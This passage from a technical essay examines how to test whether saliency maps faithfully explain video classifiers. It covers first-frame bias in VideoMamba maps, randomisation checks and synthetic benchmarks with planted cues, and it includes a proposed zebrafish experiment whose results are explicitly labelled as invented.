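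READ needs one forward pass and no backward pass, which saves a lot of memory. Its sum is exact within a layer, but the step from that layer to the final score is approximate.

In another experiment, Trędowicz and colleagues ran clip B through the network while holding some internal values fixed at those from clip A. Fixing only the gate, a set of multipliers applied after the scan, made the network return A's label for 88% of 40 pairs from Something-Something V2 and 92% from Kinetics-400. Fixing the values that control the scan did so for at most 2%. They take this as support for keeping the gate in READ's calculation as a fixed multiplier. But the gate also depends on the frames, and READ doesn't trace that dependence, so it may miss much of what decides the label.

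The main test subtracts the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC, so a higher score is better. It fills removed parts with the clip's mean colour. The table gives the results for the small version of VideoMamba. The third dataset, COIN, is a collection of instructional videos. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, and MambaLRP is relevance propagation adapted to Mamba networks.

| | Centre | Random | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
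|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, Something-Something V2 | −0.010 | −0.025 | 0.095 | 0.081 | **0.184** | 0.154 |
| Frames, Kinetics-400 | −0.010 | −0.024 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.139 | **0.144** |
| Frames, COIN | −0.003 | −0.018 | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.253 | **0.298** |
| Regions, Something-Something V2 | 0.101 | −0.031 | 0.281 | 0.205 | **0.451** | 0.364 |
| Regions, Kinetics-400 | 0.053 | −0.029 | 0.241 | 0.236 | **0.536** | 0.433 |
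| Regions, COIN | 0.009 | −0.032 | 0.209 | 0.250 | **0.564** | 0.467 |

The random control scores slightly below zero because of where the test samples the curves. The deletion clips keep from 15/16 down to 2/16 of the original, slightly more on average than the insertion clips, which keep from 1/16 up to 14/16. Chance level is therefore about −0.03.

On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP's gap is 0.139 for frames and 0.536 for regions. If most frames of a clip show the same scene, the order in which the test removes them makes little difference, and even a perfect ranking gets a small gap. The difference between the two gaps therefore doesn't mean that MambaLRP locates evidence four times as well in space as in time. It is fairer to compare different methods at the same level. READ leads MambaLRP by only 0.005 for frames and trails it clearly for regions. With the smallest network, MambaLRP also had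 the better frame scores on Kinetics-400 and COIN.

The main text of *READ* mentions a ROAD evaluation in the appendix, but the appendix describes a second test that deletes patches from the sequence. The ranks of READ and MambaLRP, averaged over both tests, all datasets and three network sizes, didn't differ significantly.

The centre control shows how well a map can score without any information about the clip. On Something-Something V2, its gap for regions is about half that of Integrated Gradients. In the pointing game on the same dataset, it hit an annotated hand or object in 70% of frames, the same as Integrated Gradients. Layer-CAM hit one in 66% of frames, READ in 81% and MambaLRP in 90%. People tend to film objects in the middle of the picture, so a hit rate of 70% is no evidence that a map reflects the network.

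### Always the first frame

Trędowicz and colleagues also counted how often each method gave its highest frame score to frame 0, the first frame, in 300 clips per dataset:

| | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 86.7% | 14.7% | 67.0% | 28.0% | 6.2% |
| Something-Something V2 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| COIN | 71.7% | 9.0% | 12.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

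The scan order could produce this pattern. The backward scan starts with the last frame and reaches frame 0 just before the classification token. Suppose every frame adds the same amount and the state keeps 80% of its content from one frame to the next. In a 16-frame clip, the last frame's contribution has shrunk to $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%, by the end of the scan, while frame 0's has not shrunk. A method that tracks the size of these contributions will favour frame 0 whatever the clip shows. READ is less affected because it gives evidence for and against the label opposite signs, and the fading weakens both.

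To separate the effect of the scan from that of the content, Trędowicz and colleagues made maps for 40 clips of pure noise and correlated the frame scores with the frame numbers. With the network for Something-Something V2, the correlation was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so scores tended to fall from the first frame onward. For READ it was 0.07, about the same as for random scores. On Kinetics-400 it was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ, so READ reduced the bias there but did not remove it.

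This is strong evidence that the scan order influences the maps, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful, because the network uses the same scan. If the contributions of later frames fade before they reach the classification token, changing frame 0 should affect the answer more than changing frame 15, and a faithful map should give frame 0 more weight, even for a clip of noise. By the same argument, when READ divides by how much could have arrived from each frame, it may remove real differences in how much the network relies on each frame along with the bias.

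The removal scores fit this caution. On Something-Something V2, MambaLRP chose frame 0 five times as often as READ but had a better frame gap. On Kinetics-400, Integrated Gradients was much less biased than MambaLRP, but its gap was about half as large. Leaving out READ's corrections, including that division, raised its frame gap from 0.154 to 0.174 on Something-Something V2 but lowered it from 0.144 to 0.128 on Kinetics-400.

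A direct test would replace each frame of a clip in turn and measure how much the classifier's confidence drops. If replacing frame 0 doesn't lower confidence more than replacing other frames on average, a method that ranks frame 0 first in 87% of clips is wrong about most of them. The replacement would have to be equally disruptive at every position, which is hard to arrange at the edge of a clip.

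The bias also affects comparisons of maps with annotations. COIN marks when each step of a task happens, and Layer-CAM's top frame fell inside the marked step in only 17.7% of clips, against 44.3% for random scores. The centre control gives every frame the same score, so its top frame was probably always frame 0. It scored 7.3%. If Layer-CAM is right 7.3% of the time when it picks frame 0 and half the time otherwise, it should score $0.717 \times 0.073 + 0.283 \times 0.5 = 0.19$, close to the measured value. The first-frame preference therefore explains most of its poor result.

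READ had the best score, 53.3%, but its advantage is uncertain. The random control doesn't depend on the network, yet its score varied between 44.3% and 52.0% across the three network sizes, so differences of a few points on 300 clips may be noise.

### Randomising attention weights

Some networks compute importance weights and multiply their features by them, so a researcher can randomise those weights directly. Rizzo, Conati and colleagues did this for temporal colour constancy in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (2022). The task is to estimate the colour of the light in the last frame of a clip so that a camera can correct for it. They used 600 phone videos of 3 to 17 frames and measured the error as the angle between the estimated and true colours.

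They compared attention, which a separate module computes, with confidence, an extra channel that the network learns together with its other features. They also combined the two. Each version could weight regions, frames or both, which made nine models. Two tests, adapted from research on language, followed:

1. Replace the learned weights with random ones. The error should rise.
2. Build a simpler network that can't relate neighbouring regions or frames to each other, and give it the weights that the full network learned. It should do better than with its own weights, and better than the full network with random weights.

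All nine models passed the first test, with large effects. Only three passed the second: confidence over regions, confidence over regions and frames, and the combined version over regions. All three models that used attention alone failed it, as did every model that weighted only frames. Rizzo and colleagues conclude that confidence over regions is faithful here, unlike attention.

The first test is a fairly weak requirement. The later layers never received random weights in training, so the error may rise because the features are unfamiliar. A grey frame in a clip causes the same problem. The second test is questionably strict, because it measures whether the attention weights help a different, simpler network. They could describe the original model correctly and still be useless to that network.

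Rizzo and colleagues suggest that the models that failed the first half of the second test don't use their attention weights. That is hard to reconcile with the first test, where randomising those weights clearly increased the error. A safer conclusion is that the weights didn't transfer useful information to the simpler network. The study also covers only one task and one dataset, and its models estimate a colour instead of choosing a label.

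### Why passing is not enough

All the real methods in the VideoMamba study passed the randomisation test. After Trędowicz and colleagues randomised every weight, the correlation between each method's old and new maps was below 0.1. Randomising everything at once also avoids the problem of lower layers keeping their trained weights.

The label test showed larger differences between the methods. For a randomly chosen label, the correlation with the original map was at least 0.70 for Layer-CAM, but its absolute value was below 0.14 for MambaLRP and below 0.06 for READ. With the runner-up label, the correlation was 0.70 for MambaLRP and 0.45 for READ. A high correlation is less of a concern here, because the runner-up is often a similar action that depends on the same hand and object.

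Integrated Gradients had the best results on both checks in the comparison on Something-Something V2, with a correlation of 0.01 after randomisation and 0.32 for the runner-up label. But of the four methods on that dataset, it had the smallest gap between insertion and deletion, for both frames and regions. So a method that responds strongly to the weights and the label doesn't necessarily rank the evidence well.

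Trędowicz and colleagues list a correlation of 1.00 for their random control because they kept the same random map throughout. If they had drawn new numbers each time, the correlation would have been about zero, and the control would have passed both checks as well as any real method. A perfectly faithful map with its ranking reversed would also pass whenever the original did. A map must pass these checks if it is to show what the network learned, but passing is not enough, because a map can change with the network and still mark the wrong frames.

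## Synthetic videos with a known cue

On natural clips, nobody knows in advance which frames a map should mark. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by making videos with a planted cue, a feature whose relation to the label is known, then training a network on them and checking whether the maps mark the cue. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that when a map looks surprising, one visual inspection can't show whether the explanation method failed or the model has a flaw. A planted cue could distinguish the two, but only if the experimenter also knows that the network uses it.

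### The data and the network can disagree

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about the data (which features determine the label) from ground truth about the model (which features influence its output, including any it should not have used). Faithfulness depends only on the ground truth about the model. If a map misses a planted cue, the explanation method may have failed, or the map may be right because the network did not use the cue.

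*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises the same objection to tests that take their ground truth from a dataset. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments that support this objection, in which neural networks didn't necessarily use the important features in synthetic data.

If the planted cue is the only difference between the labels, an accurate network must use at least part of it. But when two cues predict the label equally well, accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses. Finding out requires conflict clips, in which the two cues point to different labels. For example, if a network has learned that both a wide tail swing and a moving corner mean "spontaneous", its label for a clip with a wide swing and a still corner shows which cue decides its answer.

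Another option is to explain a model whose rule is already known, such as a linear one. *The Blame Problem* considers this more principled, but notes that it requires defining the correct scores separately for each type of model. For a network that counts upward steps of a cup, the correct score for a single frame isn't obvious.

### The nearest benchmarks

No preprint seems to introduce a set of synthetic videos for scoring saliency maps. Recent video benchmarks that mark the evidence rely on people to mark it. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) introduces questions about videos whose answers are supported by human-verified time segments and object outlines. *EG-VQA* (2026) pairs answers with time intervals and descriptions of events, and reports that strong models can answer correctly while citing the wrong evidence. It calls agreement with the annotated evidence "evidence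 faithfulness", although this measures plausibility.

*ExDDV* (Hondru, Hogea and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 5,400 real and deepfake videos in which people clicked on the visible artefacts. A detector might rely on traces of the forgery that nobody noticed, so the clicks don't reliably show what it uses.

For still images, CLEVR-XAI comes closer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as an object's colour, and the program that generates the questions records which objects matter. One score is the share of the explanation map that falls on those objects. The set has 10,000 images and about 140,000 questions, so the same image appears with different questions. A map that always marks the most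 conspicuous object would do badly because the correct region changes with the question.

The test also uses unaltered images and the original network, so it avoids the problem of replacing parts of an image. But it assumes that the network uses the objects needed to answer the question. Arras and colleagues made this more likely, though not certain, by removing information from the background and crowding the objects together so that a network can't easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

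In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured how much a network relies on each part of a bird. They rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, then rendered each test bird again with one part missing. They measured the importance of that part by how much the network's score fell, and a map should rank the parts in the same order. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak isn't outside the training distribution.

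Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that the methods tended to locate important areas but ranked them poorly. The rankings may be poor partly because the birds' parts are redundant. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a bird missing one part can usually still be identified from the other four. If the species are a random sample of the combinations, this is true for about 86% of species when the tail is missing and 96% when the eyes are missing. Removing one part therefore has little effect on an ideal classifier, and the order of these small effects may be partly arbitrary. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats each part separately, which a real network need not do.

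It is also useful to include patterns that don't affect the label. The synthetic images in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) contain 16 kinds of abstract pattern, of which only 12 are used in the rules that determine the labels. The paper uses these images to test its own system, which explains predictions through named concepts. In a test of saliency maps, irrelevant patterns would show how often a method marks something just because it stands out.

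### Time series with informative cells

Of the existing benchmarks, the one in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) is closest to video in how it treats time. Each example is a noise-filled grid of 50 measurements at 50 moments. The program that generates the examples adds 1 to the cells in a known box for one label and subtracts 1 for the other. In some versions, the box is small, lasts only a few moments, or changes position between examples.

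Ismail and colleagues tested recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks that were more than 95% accurate. The maps often identified the right moment but marked nearly all measurements at that moment, whether or not they were informative. For video, the equivalent would be a map that identifies the right frame but highlights all of it.

They measured precision, the share of the marked cells that are informative, and recall, the share of the informative cells that the map marks. Recall is difficult to interpret as faithfulness because the network may not need the whole box, as Ismail and colleagues recognise. In the version with independent Gaussian noise, a network that averages $n$ informative cells has an accuracy of

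$$\Phi(\sqrt{n}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One cell gives 84% and three give 96%. If the box had 100 cells, a network could pass the 95% threshold using three of them, and a perfectly faithful map would have a recall of 3%.

Ismail and colleagues also ran a deletion test in which they replaced cells with fresh values from the original distribution. This answers the off-distribution objection well, and they could do it because they knew how the data were generated. Surprisingly, the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall. This may be because each step removed a fixed share of the map's total score rather than a fixed number of cells. Removing 20% of the score would replace 500 of the 2,500 cells if the map spread its scores evenly, but perhaps only ten if the map were sharply peaked. The evenly spread map would then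 produce the steeper fall just because more of the input had been replaced.

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the *FunnyBirds* approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, but not to video. They calculate true importance the same way occlusion does, so an occlusion method that removes the same parts in the same way would get a perfect score by definition. On video, this calculation would also miss the importance of duplicate frames, as occlusion does.

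### A proposed experiment with rendered fish

The zebrafish case suggests a video version. The experiment below is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

A program draws a larva's tail in the format of Breier and Onken's clips, with a patch of faint texture in the top left corner to represent the gel. The tail swings by either 17% or 48% of its length, the averages for prey and spontaneous bouts, and this alone determines the label. The corner either stays still or trembles. Crossing the two movements gives four kinds of clip:

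| | Corner still | Corner moving |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow swing, labelled "prey" | Cues agree | Cues conflict |
| Wide swing, labelled "spontaneous" | Cues conflict | Cues agree |

The experimenter makes four training sets, with the two labels equally common in each, in which the cues agree in 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% of clips. At 50%, the corner carries no information about the label. At 75%, a network that used only the corner would be right three times out of four. At 100%, the training clips don't determine which of the two movements the label refers to. Networks that start from different random weights may learn different cues, so the experimenter should train several, perhaps ten, on each set.

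For the test, the program renders each fish in all four versions and keeps everything else unchanged. All the networks except those trained at 100% agreement were trained on all four kinds of clip, so the comparison needs no grey frames or blur. The training clips for the networks at 100% included each movement but none of the conflicting combinations.

With only two labels, every answer on a conflict clip follows either the tail or the corner. The error rate on these clips is therefore the share of answers that went with the corner. This measure is rather crude, because a network can follow the corner every time and still give the tail some weight. A finer measure uses the score $s$, the logit for "spontaneous" minus the logit for "prey". Write $s_{wm}$ for a wide swing with a moving corner, $s_{ns}$ for a narrow swing with a still corner, and so on. The average effects of the tail and the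 corner are

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{wm} - s_{nm}) + (s_{ws} - s_{ns})\big], \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{wm} - s_{ws}) + (s_{nm} - s_{ns})\big],$$

and the network's reliance on the corner is $r = |C| / (|C| + |T|)$. Suppose the scores are 2 for a wide swing with a moving corner, −1 for wide and still, 1 for narrow and moving, and −2 for narrow and still. The network gets every conflict clip wrong, but $T = 1$ and $C = 3$, so $r$ is 0.75. A map that gives a quarter of its total to the tail would be about right.

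Only then does the experimenter look at the maps. For each network, the corner's share is the sum of the absolute scores in the corner, divided by the sum over the corner and the tail together. If a method is faithful, this share should rise and fall with $r$. The two needn't be equal, since methods scale their scores differently, so a rank correlation across the 40 networks would be a fair test. Results might look like this:

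| Cues agree in training | Accuracy, agreeing clips | Accuracy, conflict clips | Corner's share, method 1 | Corner's share, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 97% | 4% | 5% |
| 75% | 97% | 93% | 9% | 6% |
| 95% | 98% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 100% | 98% | **12%** | 81% | **6%** |

At 50% agreement, both methods seem to work, so a researcher who tested only at that level would not notice that method 2's maps mark the tail regardless of what the network has learned.

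The networks in the full table also differ in their training data, though, so a stricter comparison uses only the ten trained at 100% agreement. These were all trained on the same clips, but some may have learned the tail and others the corner. If a method gives the corner a large share only for the networks that fail on conflict clips, its maps must reflect what each network learned, not just movement in the clips.

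### Reading the bottom row

The network in the bottom row is right on 98% of agreeing clips but only 12% of conflict clips, where its answer follows the corner 88% of the time. With 500 conflict clips, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. Yet method 2 puts its map on the tail. For most conflict clips, a map that shows only the tail as the reason for the answer is plausible but unfaithful.

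One thing to check before rejecting the method is whether the maps come from clips with a still corner. The network may classify these clips as "prey" because the corner is still, but the proportional rule of relevance propagation assigns no relevance where the optical flow is zero. The map would then highlight the tail even if the network relied on the corner. The method would still fail to show what the network uses, but the failure might be limited to still cues, and the same method might do well on clips with a moving corner.

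The point also applies to the real fish maps. Breier and Onken say that the corner played a role only in "spontaneous" answers, and it didn't stand out in their average map for prey bouts. If their software used a rule of this kind, it would have given a still corner no relevance even if the network treated still gel as evidence of a prey bout.

The other check is the sign of the scores. For a fish with a narrow swing and a moving corner, the network outputs "spontaneous" despite the tail. A method with signed scores might correctly mark the tail as strong evidence *against* that label, but a heatmap of absolute values would hide whether the evidence is for or against it. If method 2 gives the tail positive scores on clips where the corner is moving, and leaves the corner unmarked, the tail map is wrong.

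A map can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose a network gets 97% of conflict clips right, but its map is bright in the corner. The map wrongly suggests that the network relies on the corner, and a laboratory might spend weeks trying to remove a shortcut that the network never learned.

### Moving the cue through time

The same approach can test whether a method finds the right moment. In most 16-frame clips, a dot flashes for one frame, either above or below the tail, and its position determines the label. During training, the flash appears equally often at each of the 16 frame positions. A few clips have no flash and a random label, so that the network also learns what an empty clip looks like.

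The experimenter then renders one test clip 16 times, moving the flash from the first frame to the last. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the network's confidence with the flash in frame $k$ and $f(x^{(0)})$ its confidence with no flash, the effect of the flash at that position is

$$e_k = f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(0)}).$$

The flash clips would help explain why some methods nearly always gave the first frame the highest score in the VideoMamba maps. That bias could have come from the maps or from the network, and $e_k$ measures the network's own bias. If the effect shrinks from 0.45 to 0.10 as the flash moves, the network responds less to a flash in some positions, and a faithful map may be fainter there. But the map's peak should still move with the flash, because no other frame contains evidence for the label. A method that always picks the first frame would be right in only one of the 16 versions.

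Scoring has to allow for coarse maps. A Grad-CAM map with two time steps can only show which half of the clip contains the flash. A peak one frame away from the flash also shouldn't count as an error, because the flash changes the optical flow between its frame and the ones next to it.

A cue that depends only on frame order needs two flashes. If the dot appears above the tail and then below it, the label is "down", and if it appears below and then above, the label is "up". Clips with either label contain the same two pictures. The flashes should be in neighbouring frames, because otherwise the timing of a single flash can reveal the order. For example, an upper flash in the first frame of the clip must have come before the lower one. With neighbouring frames, a single flash reveals the order only at the two ends of the clip, and a network that used only its timing would reach just 53% accuracy.

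A network that does much better must use both flashes, and swapping them should reverse its answer. The correct frame scores are high for the two flashes and near zero elsewhere. These scores are the same for "up" and "down", so even perfect frame scores don't explain why the network chose one label over the other. The clip could also include a third flash, in the middle of the tail, that never affects the label. If a method scores this flash as highly as the other two, the method is probably marking whatever is conspicuous.

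### Swimming without a pool

Videos of people raise a similar problem to the fish experiment. A classifier trained on ordinary footage could recognise "swimming" from the strokes or from the water, because the two nearly always appear together. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that maps for 3D convolutional networks need to show whether the network uses motion or just context, and proposes a method that extracts the temporal part of an existing map. Vasu and colleagues similarly suggest using their separate masks to find networks that depend on the background.

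Ordinary swimming clips alone are not enough to check either aim, because the strokes and the water always appear together. The conflict clips would show someone practising strokes on a bench in a gym, and someone standing still in a pool. If a network classifies the clip of the person in the pool as "swimming" but not the clip of the person on the bench, it relies on the water. A map of an ordinary swimming clip that marks only the arms would then be misleading. Whether strokes on a bench count as swimming doesn't matter, because the clips are meant to test which cue determines the network's output.

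Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a similar dataset of still images, in which objects are pasted onto unrelated backgrounds and each picture has two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. A faithful map should mark different regions for the two classification tasks. A video version could paste a moving swimmer into a gym, but the swimmer's outline might flicker, and a network could learn to use the flicker. Also pasting swimmers into pools by the same procedure would make the flicker equally common in both scenes.

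### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests the experimenter knows which cue to look for, but a laboratory that receives a trained network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the cue is unknown, using still images. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They paired each shortcut with one label.

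They first used a form of the conflict test to measure whether the networks relied on the shortcut. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network had not assigned to the shortcut's label, added the shortcut, and measured how often the network's answer changed to that label. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for all labels and all three shortcuts.

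They then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, using structural similarity (SSIM). These are the results for images that contain the tag:

| | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | **0.76** |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
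| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the maps resembled the ideal map more when the network used the tag than when it didn't. On the dog photographs there was little difference, and the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map more when the network didn't use the tag. So a highlighted tag in a dog photograph was hardly any evidence that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably showed when the network relied on the blurred background.

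The differences between neighbouring columns are more informative than the absolute values. When Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measure to heatmaps of pure noise in a toy task, the noise scored 0.965.

Adebayo and colleagues also examined images without the shortcut, which may be all a user has if nobody suspects one. On these images, they compared the maps of a network that had learned the tag with those of a normal network. They conclude that a user wouldn't detect the shortcut from the maps, but the SSIM values don't clearly support this. For three of the four methods, the values were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or close to it by their own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but those of two normal networks might differ just as much, and the reported comparison doesn't include such a pair. A map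 can hardly mark a tag that isn't in the picture, so failing to reveal the shortcut on such images doesn't make it unfaithful.

Their study of 200 people gives more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without a warning about shortcuts, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed network a median of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, while those who saw only the predictions gave both a 4. The maps may have helped a little, but a 3 is far from a rejection. Warning people who saw the maps didn't lower their rating of the flawed network. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores, which measure how much a chosen concept matters to the network, gave it a median of 2.

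Cardozo and colleagues replied that the information is in the explanations even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. One of their shortcuts was a small square in the top left corner, much like the gel. The classifier was right 80% of the time when given heatmaps, compared with 50% expected by chance. It was right 84% of the time even for images that had the shortcut's label but not the square.

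This shows that the maps differ consistently, but not that anyone could find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from labelled maps of networks with the shortcut it was meant to detect, and a laboratory could supply those examples only if it already knew what to look for.

The moving gel is a real case in which maps led researchers to something unexpected, but the conditions were favourable. The cue was present in the clips they examined, it stayed in one place, and it stood out when many maps were averaged. A shortcut with no fixed location, such as a slight difference in lighting or playback speed, would probably be much harder to notice.

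### From simple clips to real footage

An explanation method that works on synthetic videos might still fail on real ones. Hesse and colleagues accept that their synthetic birds don't fully represent natural images, and recommend also using benchmarks with natural images. They tried adding real backgrounds and textured body parts, and report that their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. That is mildly reassuring for still images, but real backgrounds may matter more in video, where a moving camera shifts the whole picture.

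The objection applies more to a method's successes than to its failures. A method that finds the flash in an almost empty clip may still miss it in a crowded one. But if a method always marks the first frame, wherever the flash is, there is little reason to expect it to do better on real footage. Some failures could still be specific to simple clips. A perfectly still background has zero optical flow, which is rare in real recordings, and this could cause methods that multiply by the input to miss a cue.

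In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that comparing explanations with an ideal answer has limitations, as does checking whether the model is sensitive to the inputs marked as important. They propose a measure that needs neither. But it's hard to see how to find out what a network relies on without testing its sensitivity to inputs.

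Planting cues in real footage is a good compromise, and Adebayo and colleagues have done the same with images, using X-rays. The zebrafish recordings would suit this approach well. Breier and Onken's corrected clips have white squares in the left corners, and an experimenter could fill the upper one with real gel footage from the original recordings, leaving the real tail in place. The gel moves in spontaneous bouts and seems to stay still in prey bouts, so the experimenter could control how often its movement agrees with the label by choosing which footage to insert.

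If the saliency methods rank in the same order on the rendered and the real fish videos, the cheaper rendered clips are probably good enough for comparing the methods. If the rankings differ, the results on real footage should carry more weight.

Even then, the gel is an easy cue in that it has a location. A fuller set of tests would include a shortcut without one, such as playing all the spontaneous bouts slightly faster. Conflict clips could still measure how much a network relies on speed, but no region or frame would be the right one to highlight, and a heatmap that highlighted the tail would still look convincing.
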